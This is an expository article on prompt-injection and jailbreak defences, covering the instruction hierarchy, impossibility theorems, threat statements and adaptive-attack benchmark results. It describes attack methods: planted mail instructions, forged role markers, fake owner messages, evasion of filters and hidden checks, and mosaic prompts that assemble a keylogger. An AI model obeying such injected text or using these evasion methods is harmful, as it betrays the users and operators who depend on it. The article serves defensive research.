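# Defending language models against prompt-level attacks: adaptive attackers, upkeep and whole-system safety

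## Prompt-level attacks and the defences against them

A prompt-level attack is input, usually ordinary text, that makes a large language model do something its developer, operator or user does not want. The attacker does not change the model's code or weights (the numbers set by training) or need access to the company's computers. The two main kinds are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to give help that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. Developers have built many defences against both, but these have not fully solved the problem so far because of how models take in text.

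### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. It predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Anything the model is to take into account must be in that sequence. So when a company builds a product on a model, its software joins text from different people: the company's standing instructions, whatever the user typed, and whatever the system has fetched.

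OpenAI documents one such layout for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a special marker token, a header that names the sender's role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. In the guide's example, a system message gives the date and some settings, a developer message asks for a friendly tone and lists the available weather tools, and a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model calls a tool, and the tool's answer (sunny, 20 degrees) is added to the end of the sequence as another message. Software converts the whole sequence into a single series of numbers. In form, the weather report differs from the developer's instructions only in its position and the few tokens that label it.

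The roles carry rank. When instructions conflict, system text should win over developer text, developer text over the user's, and tool results come last. Researchers call this an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, illustrate it with a system message that forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a user who asks for the PIN: the model should refuse. They also write the rule down exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that the instructions of the $i$-th role allow, counting from the top. Then

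$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction counts as long as the model can obey it together with everything above it. Otherwise it drops out.

Training teaches a model to follow the instruction hierarchy, but nothing in the model enforces it, and following it depends on the same next-token prediction as everything else the model does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the program's command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. A language model has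 no equivalent separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly.

Marker tokens are a weak barrier between trusted instructions and outside text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool output enters the same stream as the system prompt and the role markers, so a malicious tool result can imitate the markers. A server can ensure that outside text never turns into genuine markers. In the paper's tests, this cut the success rate of such forgeries by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points, because the model still treated the forged messages as genuine based on their wording.

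Wording generally seems to matter more than labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped copies of the same ordinary web passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. When they then relabelled real user messages as tool output, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88% across four models, and "tool" no more than 20%.

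The same study also included 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools) leak a file. The success rate was 2% when the injected command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. The four models in the relabelling test had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. Still, the finding shows that a command in a web page works when it sounds like the user.

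### Who attacks whom

People mix up the two kinds of attack constantly. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes a widely read weblog, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. Asking who the attacker is and who the victim is clears up most of the confusion. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the line this way: in a jailbreak the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a bad actor works against the intent of the user. Jailbreaks mostly aim at content that could harm the public. Injections mostly harm particular people, by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending messages in their name. (Some authors also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions. An injection that arrives through a web page,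 a mail, a file or a tool result is "indirect".)

Two invented products will serve as examples from here on.

The first is a public chat service that must not give detailed help with biological weapons. Its customers, many of them students, nurses or worried parents, may ask about biology as much as they like. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to obey users and developers except in certain categories, where they must refuse or give only a safe answer (OpenAI, 2025). A customer who tries to get a weapons answer out of the chat service anyway is attempting a jailbreak. A single method that works on most forbidden questions in the field is a universal jailbreak.

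The second product is a mail assistant that processes its owner's inbox, writes summaries and can send mail. A stranger sends the owner a friendly note with a line near the bottom telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The owner, who asked for a summary, has done nothing wrong. David C describes a similar attack, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The mail assistant is more dangerous because it can act. Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the software-security project OWASP, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that an injection once produced a bad answer, but with an agent it can set off a chain of real actions.

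A model can do well in one of these products and badly in the other. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested conflicts between system and user separately from conflicts between user and tool output, and found that strong results on the first did not guarantee comparable results on the second. Several models also resisted unauthorised tool actions better than they resisted injected text that changed the facts or the language of their answer. A mail assistant with this weakness might refuse to forward the invoices but still give its owner a false summary.

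### What defenders do

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt. A developer can write warnings into the standing instructions or, as in Spotlighting, use special delimiters to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows the request.

Developers can change the model itself by training it to refuse or ignore attacks they have gathered or generated. The attacks may come from a fixed collection or, as in the work of Guo and colleagues, from a second model that keeps probing the current version during training. Such training can cause what Guo and colleagues call overrefusal, where the model learns a shortcut like "if you see a password, refuse" and turns away people with good reasons to ask.

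Classifiers leave the main model unchanged. A separate model checks the input, the output or both, and if it flags something, the system returns a stock refusal instead. Some classifiers, called probes, check the main model's internal activations instead of the text.

Hidden checks depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the suspect e-mail. If the model does not repeat the key, the e-mail has evidently changed what the model is doing, and the system flags it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the e-mail and not from the user.

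The remaining family of defences limits what the model may do instead of trying to make it impossible to fool. David C favours safeguards in ordinary program code, whose behaviour does not depend on any model's judgement. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the mail assistant cannot send mail while it handles a stranger's message. Such limits help the chat service much less, because it has no tool to take away and the harm is in the answer itself.

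### How to tell whether a defence works

Most developers begin with a static test. They run a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed and count how many get through. This is easy to do, and anyone can repeat it, but it only measures protection against attackers who never change their approach. An adaptive attacker knows the defence or probes it, and changes the attack to suit. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

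How fast an attacker can adapt depends partly on what comes back after each try. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

- With full access ("white-box"), the attacker has the weights, can watch the internal states, and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position.
- With output scores only, the attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities the system assigns to possible outputs. That is enough to notice that a rewording took a classifier from 99% sure to 90% sure, and to keep going in the same direction.
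- With answers only, the attacker sees the final text or verdict, as an ordinary customer of the chat service does.

The stranger who writes to the mail assistant may have even less access, because he never sees the assistant's reply, but he can buy the same product and practise on his own inbox. Knowledge of the defence is also separate from access to the model. For example, a customer who sees only the model's answers may have read the paper that describes the filter.

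Nearly every evaluation reports an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or targets on which the attack reaches its goal. Readers need to know which of the two is meant. Suppose a tester tries 20 phrasings of each of 50 forbidden questions, and exactly one phrasing works for each question. The success rate is 5% if measured by attempts and 100% if measured by questions.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a classifier wrongly flags. The chat service could bring its attack success rate close to zero by refusing everything about biology, but it would then be useless to the students and nurses. Even a 1% false positive rate means that a service with a million harmless messages a day turns away 10,000 of them. Lowering the attack success rate also tends to raise the false positive rate. Many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues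 had no obvious sign of harm. One was a note about company policy that asked for the deletion of a "temporary tracking file" after a calendar change. A filter strict enough to catch notes like that will also catch a lot of real office mail.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

A defender has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Cryptographers have had an answer since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. He reasoned that the method gets out sooner or later, and that an army can change a stolen key quickly but can't easily change a method that all its officers have learnt.

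For language models, the principle means that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. The defender should assume that the attacker knows the wording of the system prompt, what kind of classifier the system uses and whether it includes a dummy task. The defence can rely on a secret random key, like the one Data Sentinel uses, if the system changes the key often, but it should not rely on hiding the fact that it uses one.

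A company can still keep its filters secret. Secrecy may slow attackers down, which is useful because, as David C notes, they will probably have to refine their attacks, and failed tool calls can expose them early. But a defender should not count secrecy as part of the defence's strength. Nasr and colleagues apply the same thinking to red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system on the defender's behalf. They want companies to tell their human red-teamers about every defence in the system.

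### Three problems for the defender

Attackers adapt, so a defence's success against old attacks may predict very little about how it will do against next month's. Defences also become less effective even when nobody is targeting them specifically. New styles of attack spread, customers ask about new things, and a classifier trained on last year's traffic gets worse at judging this year's. This change in what a system receives is called drift, so somebody has to keep testing and repairing a defence for as long as the product runs.

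The third problem is that no single defence is enough. A filter lets through an attack written as a plausible office note, a trained model fails on phrasing that wasn't in its training, and limits on tools don't prevent a dangerous answer in a chat window. Tool limits can even backfire against attacks that use tools. Fogel described attacks that were made easier by a list of pre-approved commands, because the list already included the commands the hijacked agent needed.

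## Stating the threat and what the defence promises

A threat statement names what the system protects, who might attack it, what access, skill and budget that attacker has, and which outcome counts as a breach. Without these details, nobody can test a claim like "our assistant is protected against prompt injection". Here is a threat statement for each of the two example products. The amounts are made up, but a real statement needs amounts too.

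| | Chat service | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | The public, from detailed help with biological weapons | The owner's mail, contacts and money |
| Attacker | A customer with a biology degree and no weapons experience | A stranger who knows the owner's address |
| Access | Sees answers only, can open several accounts, knows how the filters work | Can send mail, never sees the assistant's output, can practise on his own copy |
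| Skill and budget | Can write simple programs; three months and $20,000 | Can use another language model to write the mails; one week and $500 |
| Breach | One method gets detailed, correct answers to at least half of a fixed list of forbidden questions | The assistant does anything its owner did not authorise, or gives a false summary |

The last row takes the most thought. The statement for the chat service counts only a universal jailbreak as a breach, on the assumption that one isolated answer is of little use to an attacker. A developer who thinks a single good answer could do serious harm should write a stricter version, which will be much harder to meet.

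For the mail assistant, the definition of a breach has to include what the owner authorised, because owners often want the assistant to obey instructions in e-mails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks the assistant to reply to legal mail and confirm receipt of finished contracts. The same reply would be a breach if the user had only asked for a summary. They also generated 4,200 pairs of business e-mails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other merely said that a reply would be fine. Two commercial-grade filters that saw only the e-mail scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

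The attacker's budget matters just as much. The same study tested an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose instructions did not authorise sending mail. Ready-made e-mails with false claims of permission made it send mail in 0.67% of cases. An attacking model that knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise its e-mail up to 15 times in each of three runs succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the owner. A threat statement that left out the attacker's knowledge and retries would fit both results.

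### Three kinds of promise

Once the threat is on paper, the developer can say what the defence promises. The strongest option is an absolute promise that no input will ever cause a breach. A cost claim is the promise that a breach takes more skill, time or money than the stated attacker has. A containment claim accepts that an attacker may fool the model completely, and promises that the damage will stay below a stated limit. In symbols:

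$$\begin{aligned}
\text{absolute:} \quad & \text{for every input } x, \text{ there is no breach} \\
\text{cost:} \quad & \text{for every attacker } a \text{ within budget } B, \ \Pr[a \text{ causes a breach}] \le p \\
\text{containment:} \quad & \text{for every input } x, \ \text{damage}(x) \le L
\end{aligned}$$

Absolute promises and containment claims cover every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, so testing can't establish them without an argument about how the system works. A cost claim covers only attackers within the budget, and tests can support it. But it can become false without any change to the system, for example when somebody publishes a cheaper attack.

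### Why a fast filter can miss a hidden request

Several groups have tried to prove that no defence can offer an absolute guarantee. The most detailed argument about filters comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They imagine a powerful, untrusted model behind a filter that checks prompts and must let ordinary ones through. The filter's builders can query the model as much as they like during training, but the finished filter lacks full access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this gap between filter and model realistic. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use the filter instead, but would then have to worry about whether the filter was trustworthy.

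Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a way of writing harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. It rests on a cryptographic assumption, the existence of time-lock puzzles. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long, predictable time to solve. The version in the proof, which Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, asks for

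$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. The solver has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. Extra computers should not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's creator knows $p$ and $q$ and has a shortcut, which is to work out $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and then $r^e \bmod n$. Take $p=3$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The shortcut gives $e = 1024 \bmod 20 = 4$, so $s = 2^4 = 16$, the same result as ten squarings. (In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody can work them out from $n$.)

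The attacker hides a request in three steps:

1. He creates a puzzle, finds the solution with the shortcut and uses it to encrypt the harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together make a string of bits that looks random.
2. He takes a small language model that writes innocent prompts. Such a model picks each token by chance, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it needs a supply of random bits. He gives it his string instead, and it writes what looks like an ordinary question.
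3. The target model works backwards from the question to the bits that produced it. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the visible question as usual.

Recovering the bits from the tokens takes some care. If a token had a one-in-four chance of appearing, two bits decide whether it does, but when it doesn't appear, those bits could be any of three combinations. The construction carries this leftover randomness over to the next token so that none is lost. A filter could also recover the bits, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look like any others.

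A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. The same trick hides a message in the answer, using a puzzle so long that even a filter with more computing time than the model can't solve it. Whether the answer is harmful depends on the hidden message. Ball and colleagues define harm through an "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult, which represents what happens when someone acts on the answer in the real world. They also show that a similar limit applies to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and that hidden prompts can get past any filter of practical speed if the model and the attacker share a secret key.

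These theorems show only that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues built theirs for the purpose. Their model has to be built with the identity of the attacker's small model, and it has to search its users' prompts for puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have turned into real attacks before. In 2016, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to be careful with models of unknown origin, but the customer of the chat service can't use this attack unless the company's model happens to contain such a decoder.

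The required gap in computing power is also large. In the formal version, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. A classifier that uses a tenth of the main model's computing power at every model size falls outside the theorem. The theorem on outputs also hardly applies to weapons recipes, because a recipe is useful only to someone who can read it, and if that person can read it without a secret key, a good enough filter can too.

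### Codes, mosaics and suppressed behaviour

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a user who tells the model to encrypt its answer with a code that the user can reverse. A filter that sees only the answer, and doesn't know the code, can't rule out that a harmless-looking string is a harmful one in encrypted form, so it has to allow everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can follow the encoding instructions accurately, and it doesn't strictly apply to a filter that also reads the prompt. Such a filter might have to work out what a program in the prompt does. No general method can do this for all programs, although Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

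Their other attack needs no code. In a "mosaic prompt", the user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and combines the answers. Their example is a program that secretly records what someone types. One conversation produces an e-mail asking the reader to download an attachment, another produces a function that logs keystrokes, and a third produces a function that sends a file to a server. Even if a filter permits only two different answers, the user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and extract a forbidden text one bit per conversation.

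Mosaics are a real problem for the chat service, because its attacker can open several accounts. But he has to know how to divide the task and how to combine the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. Someone could get it to spell out a text only by already knowing the text, so he would learn nothing from it. The attacker in the threat statement has no weapons experience, so he may fail because he doesn't know how the project is structured. In that case, the attack disproves an absolute promise but not a claim that the defence makes attacks harder.

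Both of these arguments are about filters. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, look at the trained model itself. They treat it as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one,

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of bad behaviour that is left after safety training. A prompt $s$ changes the balance. The odds that the model continues in the bad way become

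$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. Six such sentences bring the odds to about even, and nine bring them to about a thousand to one. As long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the two components differ enough, a long enough prompt will bring the behaviour back. Under some further assumptions, this is true even when the developer puts a protective instruction at the start.

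We can't use the theorem to calculate how long a prompt must be to elicit a behaviour from a commercial model unless we know $\alpha$ and how different the components are. The theorem also assumes that the model really does divide up this way, and it leaves out any separate classifier, which might notice a long run of suspicious sentences. It still gives us good reason to distrust the claim that training has removed a behaviour when it has only made the behaviour rare.

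### Theorems about prompt injection

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) published similar results for injections in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Their starting point is that a model represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way. If the two kinds of text can produce overlapping internal states, no test on those states can reliably identify a text's source. Training could teach the model to ignore irrelevant changes in wording, but it covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can write endless variants. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that untrusted wording won't affect its decisions about tools or refusals.

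The proof shows only that there is "no guarantee". It doesn't show that some variant must succeed, although parts of the paper are worded as if it did. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, two open models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. They prove that it can't make every output safe if it also leaves all safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. Because safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones, such a program must also leave some prompt on the border unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that blocks prompts outright, because it treats similar prompts on either side of the border differently. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude output filters, safety training and human review.

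The theorem of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is simpler and more useful. Say an e-mail asks the assistant to pay a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. In one case this is true, and in the other an attacker made it up. If the assistant sees exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability $\pi$ in both. Then

$$\underbrace{\pi}_{\text{pays the attacker}} + \underbrace{1-\pi}_{\text{refuses a genuine refund}} = 1,$$

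so at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. A smarter model doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the e-mail. Checking does help. The assistant could look up the approval in the company's records, verify a digital signature or ask its owner, and then the two cases no longer look the same. The theorem doesn't show that such look-alike cases exist in every product, but a mail assistant that acts on strangers' claims will meet plenty of them.

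### Promises a developer can still make

Most of these results limit how well a system can recognise bad text. A developer can still restrict what the system can do when it gets this wrong. Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt designs in which a program outside the model decides which tools it may use.

Some containment claims come with a proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. The paper's central theorem is a form of noninterference, which means, roughly, that changing the untrusted inputs does not change the protected results. One version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a common standard for judging defences against leaks, but it covers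 only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, not those whose model chooses every step as it goes.

Containment gets much harder when the agent can run arbitrary programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that no algorithm can then predict in general whether the agent will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but it is still impractical to compute. They also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A containment claim is therefore much easier to defend for a short, fixed list of actions, and it has to cover the whole system. Containment also blocks legitimate actions, since a rule that stops every refund based on an e-mail will stop the genuine ones.

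A good containment claim for the mail assistant would be that no incoming message can make it send mail to an address the owner hasn't approved. That would protect the invoices but wouldn't prevent false summaries, so the developer also needs a cost claim for those.

The chat service has to rely mainly on a claim about how much effort an attack takes, because the answer itself does the harm. None of the theorems establishes how much effort it takes to break a real filter, so the developer has to measure it and date the result. An absolute promise would be credible only for a very restricted product. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that accepts only pre-approved prompts and returns only pre-approved answers, and they compare it to a large lookup table. Even then, someone would have to check every combination of answers that a user could collect.

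## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence

To test a claim about how difficult a system is to attack, a developer needs people and programs that put in about as much effort as the attacker described in the claim, and that change the attack whenever the defence stops it. Many researchers proposing language-model defences have skipped this step, although researchers in image recognition had already learnt how misleading test results can be without it.

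### What happened to image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate a gradient and use it to work out how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the usual attacks fail by disrupting the gradient calculation, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Attacks designed to get around the disrupted gradients broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

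After that, authors began to include adaptive tests in their own papers, but these tests proved hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen later defences whose authors had all tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. The researchers concluded that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, because someone has to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

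A few defences have withstood adaptive attacks, but they have drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training a classifier on attacks still gives real robustness, but it scales badly to large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but it typically covers only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

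### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues think testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was a decade ago. Most authors use static tests, or run someone else's general-purpose attack program unchanged and with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues therefore attacked each of the twelve defences they studied separately. Their study came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

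All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to make better proposals. There are four ways to run it:

- Gradient search uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores that its own attempts earn.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far.
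- Human red-teaming leaves the proposing to people, who look at what happened and think of something else.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. They used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and attacked using both evolutionary search (up to 800 queries per scenario) and human attackers.

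The table gives the results of the evolutionary search. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. Success rates are shares of scenarios. Unless marked otherwise, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections.

| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
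|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
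| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The paper that introduced MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for static attacks. When Spotlighting was added to MetaSecAlign, the static attack succeeded in only 1% of scenarios. A developer who saw that number might reasonably have released the combination, but the adaptive search broke it in 99% of scenarios.

The remaining four defences had other benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues attacked them with reinforcement learning. RPO, a protective text optimised against known jailbreaks, failed on 98% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and gradient search did almost as well against it, at 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, failed on 100%. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in data. The attacker only had to make the model print a certain phrase, and this worked in every case. Against Data Sentinel,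 the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task from the one it had been set. The attack succeeded, and the model did the wrong task about as accurately as an undefended model.

The results varied by model and defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without any added defence, and Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive search against it from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show this. PIGuard was the most effective filter, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against them. The study is therefore evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, but it provides very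 little evidence about containment.

### Why each family failed

The attacks that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could carry out the user's request, so a helpful assistant will do both. They didn't try to make the model forget the request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the added prompts.

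The trained models had learnt to resist the attacks in their training data, but the reinforcement-learning attacker usually got past them by imitating messages from the system, which the models still trusted. Experience with image classifiers suggests that training helps when new attacks are generated against the current version of the model, though it mainly protects against the types of attack used in training. Guo and colleagues train roughly in this way.

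The filters failed partly because the attacker could see their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues fed these scores back into the search to identify which rewordings helped. Many of the successful attacks looked as harmless as the note about the tracking file. Combining several filters did not solve this. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

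Hidden checks look for a particular side effect of an injection, and the attacker can avoid causing it. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's text kept the form of the task but changed what the answers meant, so it caused no visible disturbance. To beat MELON, an attack has to work in the real run but not in the dummy run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search found such attacks in 76% of scenarios by trial and error alone. When the attacker also knew MELON's paper and code, it soon began to write attacks conditional on the task, and the rate rose to 95%.

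### How much of the success comes from adapting

Two other studies separate the effect of adapting to a defence from the effect of effort. This distinction matters because Nasr and colleagues may have got their results by trying harder than the original authors.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on two small agents and got past each one in more than 50% of 100 test cases. They also compared two attack strings made with similar search methods, one optimised against an agent with no defence and the other against the agent and its defence together. On an agent built on Vicuna-7B with a filter for text that looks like gibberish, the first string succeeded in 24% of cases and the adapted string in 76%. On Llama 3 8B with a defence that paraphrases incoming text, the success rates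 were 8% and 54%.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of the agent and of every filter. A stranger attacking a commercial mail assistant won't have these weights. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and no test combined several defences, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a current product.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used newer models and an attacker with far less access. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two in 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer who must apply a score threshold or a coding assistant that holds a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept a full history of its attempts and the replies, while the defending model received each message in a new session without that history.

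If the contest had ended after one round, the attack success rate would have been 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (These are shares of contests, each of which ended at the first success. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures in the abstract for the ICML conference.)

More tries usually bring more successes, even for an attacker who learns nothing from them. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the scenarios, comparing an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that could not. Both had 15 tries. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the model approved a program that the attacker had already repaired. The experiment is small, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

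They also found that adding one paragraph to the prompt did help in some scenarios. It told the models to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios where the attacker invented some authority, the attacker's successes fell from 23 of 90 contests to none, even though it could adapt for 15 rounds. In the password scenario, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. A defence can therefore work against an adaptive attacker for one kind of breach and be useless for another. Only one model did the attacking, so other attackers may still succeed in the two scenarios where this one failed.

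### What people find that programs miss

In image recognition, programs that need little compute find better attacks than people do. With language models, people have mostly found better attacks than such programs, because small changes in wording have large and unpredictable effects, which make gradient search less effective.

Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. On 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both the participants and the evolutionary search attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

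This comparison favours the people, because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of the program with no restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical human tester is better than a program. The nine combinations the program failed to break still matter, because a developer who had relied on the program would have called them secure.

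The biggest public test so far ran for a month in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models about 1.8 million times. The 44 scenarios included getting an agent to leak another patient's records or buy something the user must not have. Participants got immediate feedback and competed for $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules in every type of scenario.

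The attacks succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts but 12.7% of sessions. The session rate was much higher for indirect injections (27.1%) than for attacks typed straight into the chat (5.7%). A program first judged whether each attack had succeeded, and experts from government AI institutes decided appeals.

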